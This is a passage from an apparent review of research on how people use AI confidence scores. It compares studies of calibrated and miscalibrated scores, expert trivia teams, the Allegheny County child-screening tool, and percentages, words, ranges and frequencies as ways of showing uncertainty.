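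In the income experiment, the confidence scores helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, even when they couldn't see its prediction. But this did not make their decisions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit may depend on whether people know things that make up for the model's errors.

Suppose the model has 60% confidence in a prediction, and the person is right about 70% of such cases. If their mistakes are independent, the model is right in only 39% of their disagreements, so the person is better off ignoring it. But if the case is hard for everyone and the person is also right only 60% of the time, the two are equally likely to be right when they disagree. The person can then tell from the low score that the case is hard, but the score doesn't help them solve it. The participants and the model were working from much the same facts,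 so the same cases were probably hard for both.

The experiment had 72 participants split among eight conditions, so it could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. It is better evidence that people pay attention to scores than that scores have no effect on accuracy.

### Confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones

In a 2026 conference paper, *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's confidence is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. The AI was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the puzzles, which made it about twice as accurate as people working alone, who got about 26% right in a pilot study. Each answer came with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident.

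On 8 puzzles the confidence label fitted the advice, with high confidence on a right answer or low confidence on a wrong one. On 7 the label was high on a wrong answer or low on a right one, and on the other 5 it was medium. Accuracy rose by 20 points between people's first and final answers where the label fitted, but by only 2 points where it didn't.

The researchers also measured two kinds of error. For automation bias, they compared how often people gave up a correct first answer after wrong advice with how often they kept it. For conservatism bias, they compared how often people kept a wrong first answer after right advice with how often they corrected it. A value of 1 on either measure means people made the error as often as they avoided it. Participants also rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4.

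| | Automation bias | Conservatism bias | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fitted the advice | 0.14 | 0.54 | 2.21 |
| Label did not fit | 0.46 | 6.29 | 2.09 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

People gave up correct answers much more readily when the AI's wrong advice was labelled high-confidence, although they still kept them more often than not. The labels had a larger effect on how people responded to correct advice. If it was labelled low-confidence, people mostly kept their own wrong answers. Ratings of the AI's usefulness also depended more on how confident it sounded than on whether that confidence was justified.

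The experiment by Fregosi and colleagues is largely a test of discrimination, although they describe it as a study of calibration. It compares labels that pointed towards the right answer with labels that pointed away from it. Even a perfectly calibrated system is wrong on 17 of every 100 answers it marks 83%, but the study's definition would count all 17 as miscalibrated because the AI was confident and wrong.

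This is also why two pairs of figures in the automation bias column are identical. Only wrong advice can produce automation bias, and the fitting label for wrong advice is low confidence. The rise from 0.14 to 0.46 therefore means that people accepted more wrong advice when it was labelled high-confidence. This finding is important, but narrower than the claim that miscalibration increases automation bias.

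The study didn't test percentages either. The researchers chose labels partly because people interpret percentages inconsistently. They noted that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. No group saw the advice without a confidence label, so the results don't show whether people would have done better without one.

Two features of the design make the accuracy figures hard to generalise. Everyone got the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference between 20 points and 2 may come from the puzzles. People working alone were also right only about a quarter of the time, so confident wrong advice could do more damage to people who are good at the task, who have more correct answers to change.

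The high and low labels correctly indicated whether the advice was right on only 8 of the 15 puzzles, which made them nearly useless as a guide. Participants followed them anyway, and had little chance to discover the problem because they received no feedback on which advice had been wrong.

### Scores that are ten points too high or too low

The city-photo study by Li and colleagues comes closer to testing calibration in the usual sense. It used an AI that was right 70% of the time and showed average confidence scores of 60%, 70% or 80%. Participants had to identify whether each photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, which people got right about 65% of the time without help. They did 10 practice tasks with the AI and then 30 more.

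In the first experiment, which gave participants no feedback, only 26% of the group with inflated scores recognised that the AI was overconfident, and 29% of the group with deflated scores recognised that it was underconfident. Most participants thought the AI's confidence was about right. Without the correct answers, they could compare the AI only with their own guesses.

A second experiment, with 126 new participants, tested whether it helps to tell people. Before the practice tasks, each participant read that the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with an explanation of the term. They then learned after each practice task whether their final answer was right, and at the end how accurate they and the AI had been. About three-quarters of those with inflated or deflated scores now recognised the problem. In each cell below, the first figure comes from the experiment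 without this help and the second from the experiment with it:

| Average score | Adopted the AI's advice | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% → 45% | 30% → 32% | 6.5 → 7.0 |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% → 59% | 28% → 29% | 11.9 → 12.5 |
| 80% (too high) | 70% → 46% | 41% → 32% | 7.2 → 8.0 |

With the help, people accepted less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and the gain in accuracy barely changed. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, even though the predictions were as accurate as before. They seem to have concluded that an AI with bad confidence scores is also bad at recognising cities.

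The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example was an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, whereas the real gap was 10. Someone who took 20 points off a score of 80% would have put the AI's accuracy at 60%, below the 65% that people managed alone, and so would have had good reason to reject its advice. This can't be the whole explanation, because the warning about the underconfident AI also used a gap of 20 points. That should have made people follow that AI's advice much more, but they followed it hardly any more than before.

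The second experiment combined the warning with feedback, so it doesn't show which one changed people's behaviour. The results are still evidence against the idea that a warning makes a bad score harmless. People who knew about the problem did no better than those who didn't, and both groups did worse than people with accurate scores.

### How a less accurate AI can help more

Li and Steyvers tested discrimination directly. They showed 110 people a three-second animation of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. After answering, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and then learned the right one. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs.

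Their model of an ideal user, who follows the AI whenever it is the better bet, gives a standard to compare these people with. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy and $a$ the AI's. Let $d$ be the distance between the AI's typical confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The AUROC is then $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ideal user's accuracy is

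$$P = h\bigl[a\,\Phi(r) + (1-a)\,\Phi(r+d)\bigr] + a\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr]$$

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(h)-\operatorname{logit}(a)}{d} - \frac{d}{2}$$

The first term covers the cases where the user keeps their own answer, and the second covers those where they follow the AI and it is right. $\Phi(r)$ is the share of the AI's right answers that the user turns down because the confidence is too low, and $\Phi(r+d)$ is the share of its wrong answers that they turn down. This version assumes that the user is equally likely to be right on every trial. The last column below puts each group's figures into the formula:

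| AI's accuracy | AUROC | People alone | People with the AI | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People using the AI that was right only 55% of the time, slightly less often than they were on their own, reached 78% accuracy. People using a 66%-accurate AI with less informative confidence scores reached only 67% to 73%. The less accurate AI's scores had an AUROC of 0.99, so they nearly always showed whether its answer was right. People could use its answer on the 55% of trials where it was right and their own on the rest. If the scores separated right from wrong answers perfectly and people were right on 57% of the remaining trials, their overall accuracy would be about 81%.

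People came within four points of the ideal in every group, which shows that they can make good use of a confidence score when it is informative. Someone who also took account of how sure they felt on each trial could still have done better than the formula's ideal.

The conditions were favourable because participants learned the right answer after every trial and could work out what the scores meant. Few people who use AI at work get such prompt feedback, and real scores are seldom as informative. Srey and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 for a small language model, which was one of the good results in their study. Scores with that AUROC might not make up for the extra mistakes of a less accurate AI.

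### Expert players who looked at other evidence

Participants in an experiment have little information besides the score, but in practice people often also have an explanation, a second opinion or their own expertise. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments, with 16 AI systems as possible teammates. For part of each game, a human team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer.

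The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen AI was right 59% of the time, but after the collaboration the final answers were right 82% of the time. Teams rarely gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one (1.7% of 666 opportunities) and failed to adopt an available right answer slightly more often (3.9% of 998).

Confidence scores seem to have had little to do with this. One of the researchers used recordings of the games to note the reasons teams gave for changing their answers. The most common was that the two AIs agreed, followed by the players' own knowledge. According to the paper's appendix, confidence was the deciding factor in only 1.6% of the revisions, and the teams that relied on it were right 54.5% of the time. The main text gives these figures as 2.2% and 52.3%.

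Gor and colleagues conclude that confidence is barely better than chance when humans and AIs disagree. But their appendix figures imply about 11 decisions, 6 of them right, which gives a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points either way. The study is much stronger evidence that players seldom cited the scores than that the scores were useless. Players could also have noticed a score without mentioning it.

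The players had some reason to be wary of the scores. On one question, they had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Different people had built these systems by different methods, so their scores weren't on the same scale. In another game, one AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while a second gave a different answer with 80%. The players preferred the second because its explanation cited the question's wording, and its answer was right.

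Other cues can mislead people too. In 31 cases, a team's wrong first answer matched one AI's answer while the other AI had the right one. In 20 of those cases, the team did not adopt the right answer. Removing the confidence scores would not have solved this problem.

The players were experts, and the question writers had deliberately chosen topics on which people and AIs have different strengths. Zhang and colleagues expected collaboration to help in roughly this situation. The AI systems used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current systems.

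### Following wrong advice that had no score

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people which of two meals would be better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, participants chose alone, chose again after seeing the AI's answer, and then could choose a third time with one of six kinds of extra help. Only one group of 18 people saw confidence scores, and only at the third stage.

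The second stage therefore shows how people respond to an answer without a score. When the AI was wrong, participants gave up 94 of the 203 correct answers they had started with, or 46%. When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers, or 42%. So a developer can't assume that removing a confidence score will make people more careful.

At the third stage, the group with scores became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004). These participants followed right advice more often and wrong advice less often than they had at the second stage. They also rated the AI as more accurate than the systems they had used before. This is another case where reliance improved but trust didn't. One participant in this group wrote, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level."

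The improvement is hard to attribute to the AI's confidence score, because these participants saw two percentages. The second was an estimate of their own likelihood of choosing the right meal. Chen and colleagues produced it by giving GPT-4o the person's earlier choices, the nutritional details of the current meals and the correct answer. If GPT-4o predicted a wrong choice, the low percentage could serve as a hint to switch. A real system couldn't offer this hint because it wouldn't have the correct answer.

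The study also had no group that got a third chance without extra help. Two other groups, who entered their own confidence or answered questions from the AI, did not improve significantly, which suggests that a third chance alone wasn't enough. But with 18 people in each group, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another are weak evidence of a real difference between them. The study is consistent with confidence scores helping, but it can't establish that they do.

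### Miscalculated risk scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, produced something like a natural experiment. Since 2016, the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool shows a score from 1 to 20 based on the predicted risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. This is a risk score, not a confidence score, but both give a precise-looking number to someone who has to make a decision.

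For some cases, the tool calculated the score from incorrect inputs, so staff saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff had seen with the corrected ones. Staff changed their decisions after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

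The staff could catch some of these errors because they had spoken to the person making the report and could look up the family's history in the county's records. Participants in the dot and city-photo experiments had no such evidence. Having other evidence isn't always enough, though. The officer who arrested Jason Killinger in Reno had some and still preferred the software's result.

In this study, an override that agreed with the corrected score may still not have been the best decision for the child, because that score is only the tool's prediction. The staff may also have caught the most obvious errors and missed subtler ones. Even so, they were trained people making real decisions, and they still used their judgement when they were shown a score.

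### When a score changes the number of errors

A score can affect accuracy only by changing how people resolve disagreements with the AI. Let $n_s$ be the number of disagreements at score $s$, $q_s$ the share of them in which the AI is right, and $w_s$ the share in which the person is right. Let $\Delta_s$ be how much more often people switch to the AI's answer with the score than without it. If the extra switches are typical of the disagreements at that score, the number of right decisions changes by

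$$\sum_s n_s\,\Delta_s\,(q_s - w_s)$$

Suppose the AI gives a high score in 20 of the 38 disagreements from the opening example and is right in 16 of them. It gives a low score in the other 18 and is right in 8. If the scores make people switch to the AI's answer 20 percentage points more often when the score is high and 20 points less often when it is low, people make about 2.4 more right decisions in the high-score cases and 0.4 more in the low-score cases. The gain in the low-score cases is small because the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right there.

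When a person and an AI disagree, a confidence score therefore reduces errors if it moves the person towards the answer that is more likely to be right, as it did in the dot experiment. It increases errors if it moves the person towards the other answer, as the ill-fitting labels did with the logic puzzles. The error rate stays the same if people ignore the score, or if both answers are equally likely to be right in the cases where the score changes the decision.

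The formula also shows that inflated scores aren't always harmful. If a developer raised every score in the example so that people switched 20 percentage points more often across the board, those people would make 2 more right decisions, because they had been rejecting too much good advice. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which making an AI look more confident than it was could improve people's accuracy. But in the city-photo experiment, inflated scores led to worse results than accurate ones. The effect depends on how much better the AI is than its users and how often they already follow it, and both can change after the developer sets the scores.

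Most of these experiments compare one kind of score with another. They provide good evidence that informative scores lead to better decisions than misleading ones, but much less evidence about whether people do better with a score than with the answer alone. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison directly and found no improvement in accuracy. But showing the answer alone isn't safe either, since people in the diabetes study gave up nearly half of their correct answers for wrong advice that came without a number.

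## Percentages, words, ranges and labels compared

A program whose confidence score is 83% for a mole being benign can show the exact figure, a rounded one, a range, a count of similar cases, a word such as "likely", or a green label that reads "high confidence". The format might affect how much people trust the program even when the score is the same. Few experiments with AI have tested this, because most compare confident wording with hesitant wording and never show a percentage.

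### What each format keeps and loses

| Format | Keeps | Loses | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "83%" | The system's figure | How much evidence supports it | Someone has measured the chance to the nearest point |
| "About 85%" | Nearly all of the figure | Differences of a few points between cases | The system is guessing |
| "76–90%" | How well anyone knows the figure | The best single estimate, unless the screen adds it | The developer is incompetent or evasive |
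| "83 of 100 similar cases" | The figure, and the fact that it describes a group | What counts as similar | The system has examined 100 matching moles |
| "Likely" | Roughly where the figure lies | The figure itself | A much higher or lower chance than the system meant |
| Green, "high confidence" | The band that contains the figure | Differences within the band, and where it starts | Someone has approved the answer |

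The evidence for these misreadings varies, and some are only plausible guesses. The loss of information is easier to estimate. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in Britain what percentage they took "likely" to mean. The average was 69%, with a standard deviation of 11 points, and individual answers ran from 25% to 100%. If a system uses "likely" for 75%, a typical reader will be about 13 points off. Rounding does much less damage. If scores are spread evenly over a band $w$ points wide and the reader assumes the middle, the typical (root-mean-square) error is $w/\sqrt{12}$:

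| What the reader sees | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|
| Percentage rounded to the nearest 5 | 1.4 |
| Percentage rounded to the nearest 10 | 2.9 |
| Label for a known band of 20 points | 5.8 |
| "Likely", used for 75% | 12.7 |

With 100 past cases, the standard error of an 83% score is 3.8 points, so rounding it to the nearest 5 loses little. A label loses more, and the table understates the loss because it assumes that readers know where the band begins and ends. Someone who sees only "high confidence" has to guess, as they would with "likely". Labels also exaggerate small differences at the edge of a band. If "high" starts at 80%, scores of 79% and 81% look different, while 81% and 99% look the same.

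Designers often recommend labels anyway. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of guidelines, advises developers to translate confidence into familiar concepts. If developers must show confidence directly, it suggests they consider named categories, and use numbers where people expect statistics. There is a reasonable case for labels, since Ulmer and colleagues note that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misinterpret them. But Ulmer and colleagues also cite findings that speakers tend to prefer words while listeners tend to prefer numbers, though this varies with the subject. Developers' own preferences may therefore be a poor guide to what users want.

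### What people think "85% confident" means

Readers can see how large a percentage is, but not what it is a percentage of. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 for *When Should I Trust This?* and showed them pictures of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some pictures included a confidence score of 85% or 30% under the answer.

Some participants took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview.

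These readings lead to different behaviour. A person who thinks 85% of the answer is accurate will look for the faulty part, and may not consider that the whole answer could be wrong. People make the opposite mistake when they read Turnitin's score, which is a share of the text, as a probability. A person who thinks the system has already checked its answer won't look for errors.

Most of the eight interviewees still preferred percentages, which seemed more exact than "high" and "low". A few found percentages vague because nothing explained where they came from. Eight interviews can show that a misreading exists, but not how common it is.

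### When a model writes "likely"

Words add a further problem when the writer is a language model, because the model and the reader may attach different probabilities to them. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 give a percentage for 17 expressions in short passages of text, and compared the results with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4's answers differed significantly from people's on 12 of the 17. These were some of the gaps between the medians:

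| Expression | Gap between GPT-4 and people (points) |
|---|---|
| "Likely" | 15 |
| "Probable" | 10 |
| "Unlikely" | 10 |
| "Highly likely" | 0 |
| "Almost certain" | 0 |
| "About even" | 0 |

*We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026) gives the example of a model that uses "likely" for 80% when a reader takes it to mean about 65%. A reader who looks up any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right would look this one up if it were marked "likely" and accept it if it were marked "80%". The difference would come from the level of confidence the reader understood, not from the format. The same may have happened in the experiments by Friedman and colleagues.

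GPT-4's median for "highly likely" also moved by 10 points when Tang and colleagues switched the conversation from English to Chinese.

When asked what "likely" means, a model may give a definition that it doesn't follow when it answers questions. Tang and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use by giving GPT-4 a set of measurements, such as the heights of 20 specimens, and asking it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would fall below some value. Its choices were more consistent than random ones, but well short of perfect.

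The problem seems to persist in models newer than GPT-4. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compares a range of models with a benchmark drawn from 20 studies of people. The meaning of "possible" varied most across the models, and people don't agree on it either. Asking for an explanation made each model more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. Most models could translate coherently between words and numbers in both directions, but a few did no better than chance.

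Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, looked at how often answers containing phrases like "very likely" are right. They compiled the values people attach to 115 such phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each, and prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such phrases in their answers. The human values separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and worse than chance in the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics.

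Duan and colleagues then gave each phrase a new value based on how often the answers containing it were right. They report that models often use words like "possible" with much less uncertainty than people do. But the new values depend on how hard the questions are. A model that gets 95% of easy problems right will be right on most of the ones it answers with "possible", whatever confidence the word expresses. On harder problems the same word would get a lower value, just as the mole classifier needed a new temperature at the second hospital.

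In these examples, readers take the word to mean a lower probability than the model assigned, so words should make them too cautious. This could help if the model is overconfident. If its "80%" answers are right only 65% of the time, a reader who takes "likely" to mean 65% has a more accurate estimate than the model's.

### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedging phrases on 404 people, each of whom answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight, and everyone could search the internet. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For others, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The estimated averages were:

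| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedge on half of them | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedge on half of them | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters.

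The evidence for a difference between "I" and "it" is weaker than this suggests. The two groups with hedges didn't differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, only in their willingness to use the system, which averaged 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. Comparing hedged and unhedged answers within each group even suggests the opposite. An impersonal hedge reduced agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while a first-person one reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not significant.

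The hedges were also uninformative. Kim and colleagues placed them at random, so an answer with a hedge was no more likely to be wrong than one without. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time and people agreed with it too often, so almost anything that put people off would have helped. An exploratory analysis shows both sides of this:

| | AI wrong: correct without → with hedge | AI right: correct without → with hedge |
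|---|---|---|
| First-person | 43.6% → 52.0% | 92.2% → 89.2% |
| Impersonal | 32.8% → 48.0% | 94.8% → 83.1% |

If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, random first-person hedges would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. These estimates are rough, but they are a reason not to add "I'm not sure" to every answer from a system that is usually right.

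### Longer explanations raise confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was right. Participants saw the question, the answer and an explanation, but no confidence score. In the first set of experiments, the explanations were the models' default ones. People's estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance. The models' token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

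In the second set, 179 of the participants saw model responses that varied in stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and in explanation (long, short or none). For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

The wording strongly affected people's estimates, in the expected direction. People also gave higher estimates after a short explanation than after a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", and higher still after a long one. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

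A long explanation therefore acts as a separate signal of confidence, whether or not the developer intended it to. Length could also distort comparisons of formats, because a frequency or a hedge usually takes more words than a percentage.

Steyvers and colleagues also examined what happens when the wording fits the model's internal confidence, by selecting cases where the two happened to match rather than running a new experiment. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so recognising a doubtful answer didn't help them find a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. The income experiment by Zhang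 and colleagues had much the same result with numerical scores.

### Ranges and vague caveats

Some AI systems predict a quantity, such as a house price, and can put a range around it. The best evidence on how people respond to such ranges comes from research on official statistics. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, had 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work in the United Kingdom. Some participants saw only this estimate, while others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

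The range made people see the number as more uncertain, but it didn't significantly reduce their trust in the number or in the report's writers. The verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by about three-quarters of a standard deviation and trust in the writers by about a quarter. A second experiment replicated the result for trust in the number but not for trust in the writers.

The loss of trust may have come from how much uncertainty readers imagined, not from the format. The range extended only about 5% either way, while "somewhat higher or lower" could suggest 20%, and a reader who imagined a 20% error would be right to trust the figure less. But when van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the range in their second experiment, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", it had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. People may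 not have known whether 71,000 was a lot for an unemployment figure.

Later results with ranges are similar. In a survey of 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range around COVID-19 statistics may slightly reduce trust in the number, with no effect on trust in its source (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). According to *Paper summary*, a field experiment on the BBC News website found no significant changes in trust.

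These averages include readers who disagreed with each other. An earlier review, *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describes studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

A range around a confidence score, such as "76–90% confident", is harder to understand than a range around a price because it describes uncertainty about a probability. None of these studies tested ranges around confidence scores.

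### Percentages and frequencies in skin-cancer screening

Psychologists often recommend frequencies because many people find "83 out of 100" easier to reason about than "83%". Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested both formats in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, using an AI that classified photographs of moles. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 photographs, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67%, below the AI's 80% (12 of 15).

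Each person saw one of four displays: no score, the raw percentage, a calibrated percentage or a frequency based on the calibrated percentage. For a photograph with a calibrated confidence of 72%, the frequency display read roughly as follows: in 100 similar samples, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign.

When people disagreed with the AI, only those who saw its confidence as a frequency, rather than a percentage, switched to its answer more often as its confidence rose. When a participant and the AI had made the same mistake, people who saw no score became 13 points more confident after seeing the AI agree, those who saw the raw percentage became 10 points more confident, and those who saw the frequency became slightly less confident.

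This may not be good evidence for frequencies themselves, because the sentence in the display also changed the number. It multiplied the 72% by roughly itself to get 51 out of 100. If the other cases followed the same pattern, a confidence of 95% would give about 90 correct benign cases and 60% would give only 36. The 35-point gap would become 54 on the screen, which could explain why people noticed it. A plain "72 of 100 similar answers were right" might not have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues used similar wording in the income experiment but didn't compare it with a percentage.

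No format significantly reduced overreliance. When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer this often:

| Display | Switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No score | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Frequency | 12 of 21 (57%) |

With about a dozen people in each group, chance could easily produce these differences. The AI made only three mistakes, so the results also depend heavily on three photographs. The AI's raw confidence in one of its wrong answers was 94%, so a person who followed the scores carefully would have accepted that answer.

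In a separate exploratory analysis of all the disagreements, people who saw the calibrated percentage had about four times the odds of switching to the AI's answer as those who saw no score. This is only weak support for the worry that numbers increase reliance, because the estimate is very imprecise (95% interval 1.2 to 14) and the display as a whole was not a significant factor (p = 0.10).

### Confidence inside reasoning and long answers

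Many chatbots now show some of their reasoning, which can contain signs of confidence without a score. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the reasoning*, gave 68 people fact-checking tasks with a language model's reasoning alongside its answer. Wording that expressed certainty increased trust, people's confidence in their decisions and how often they took the AI's advice, while uncertain wording reduced all three. Showing the reasoning at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

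A single score also works poorly for a long answer. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each with an 83% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 16%. A reader who sees "83%" under the text can't tell whether it applies to each claim or to the whole answer. The score also doesn't show which claims to check.

Developers can highlight the doubtful passages instead. Warren and colleagues cite one study in which highlighting made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

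Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) present *U-Lens*, a system that picks out doubtful passages, ranks them, explains why each may be unreliable and suggests what to do. Eighteen people used both U-Lens and a simpler system that only displayed confidence cues. With U-Lens, they checked answers more efficiently, divided their effort better and found the work less demanding. The study measured the benefit of the whole system, so the improvement may come as much from the explanations and suggestions as from the marking of doubtful passages.

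Mei and colleagues also watched 12 people read long answers and highlight whatever seemed uncertain. Very specific details often made them suspicious. Most research on people suggests that precision makes a speaker seem more knowledgeable, but some users may have learned that chatbots invent exact dates and figures.

A score also doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, had 240 people use AI predictions of health insurance costs. Some read that the uncertainty came from randomness in the data, and others that it came from gaps in the model's knowledge. Both explanations made people rely on the predictions less than when uncertainty wasn't mentioned, and the randomness explanation had the larger effect. That may not be the best response, because a person can't predict random variation either, but might well have information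 the model lacks.

### A percentage against words at the same level

Most of these experiments can't show whether people trust a percentage more than words that express the same confidence:

| Study | What differed between groups or answers | Use for this question |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Whether a hedge appeared, and "I" or "it" | No percentage |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Strength of the wording, and length | No percentage |
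| Sun and colleagues | Certain or uncertain reasoning | Varies the level |
| Cao and colleagues | No score, percentage or frequency | No words |
| van der Bles and colleagues | Range or verbal caveat | Not AI, levels may differ |
| Bodenberger and Thommes | Percentage or phrase | Not AI, levels matched |
| Warren and colleagues | Percentage, label, wording or sources | AI, levels loosely matched |

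Only Warren and colleagues compared percentages with words for expressing confidence in an AI's answer. After their interviews, they showed 5,151 American adults a picture of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a confidence of 85% or 30% under the answer. Others saw a high- or low-confidence label, the same information in a more prominent bubble, or icons for the sources with confident or doubtful wording. One group saw only the sources, and another saw no indicator.

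Percentages received the lowest initial trust of all the formats, and plain labels the highest. The difference was significant but small, at about an eighth of a standard deviation. Trust in answers with a percentage did not differ significantly from trust in answers with no indicator. The format had no clear effect on how accurate participants thought the answer was. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, with no sign that going from 30% to 85% had more effect than going from "low" to "high". Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer affected their trust.

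These results are evidence against the idea that a percentage has special authority, but the formats may not have conveyed equal levels of confidence. If people take "high confidence" to mean 95%, that label should get more trust than "85%". The comparison of trust also pooled high and low scores, so an 85% that raised trust and a 30% that lowered it could have cancelled out. Participants only rated a picture and made no decisions, so the experiment provides no evidence about errors.

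Bodenberger and Thommes matched the phrases to the percentages more carefully, but they used lottery tickets. They gave 200 people five tickets each, with every winning ticket paying £2, and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some people saw the chance of winning as a percentage and others saw it as a phrase. For tickets with a 75% chance, worth 150 pence on average, people asked for 154 pence when they saw "75%" and 140 pence when they saw "likely".

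They then compared the "75%" group with only the participants who had translated "likely" as 75–80%, adjusting for differences such as age and sex. The phrase still lowered the price by about 23 pence. The phrase for an even chance lowered it by about 14 pence, and the other three levels showed no significant difference. Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the lower prices to a dislike of unclear odds. Even someone whose best guess for "likely" is 75% can't be sure the writer meant that.

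People in this experiment were right to give a number more weight than a word at the same level. At 75%, the number brought their prices closer to what the tickets were worth. The result may not apply to other decisions, since officials and online participants in the experiments by Friedman and colleagues were, if anything, less willing to act on percentages than on words.

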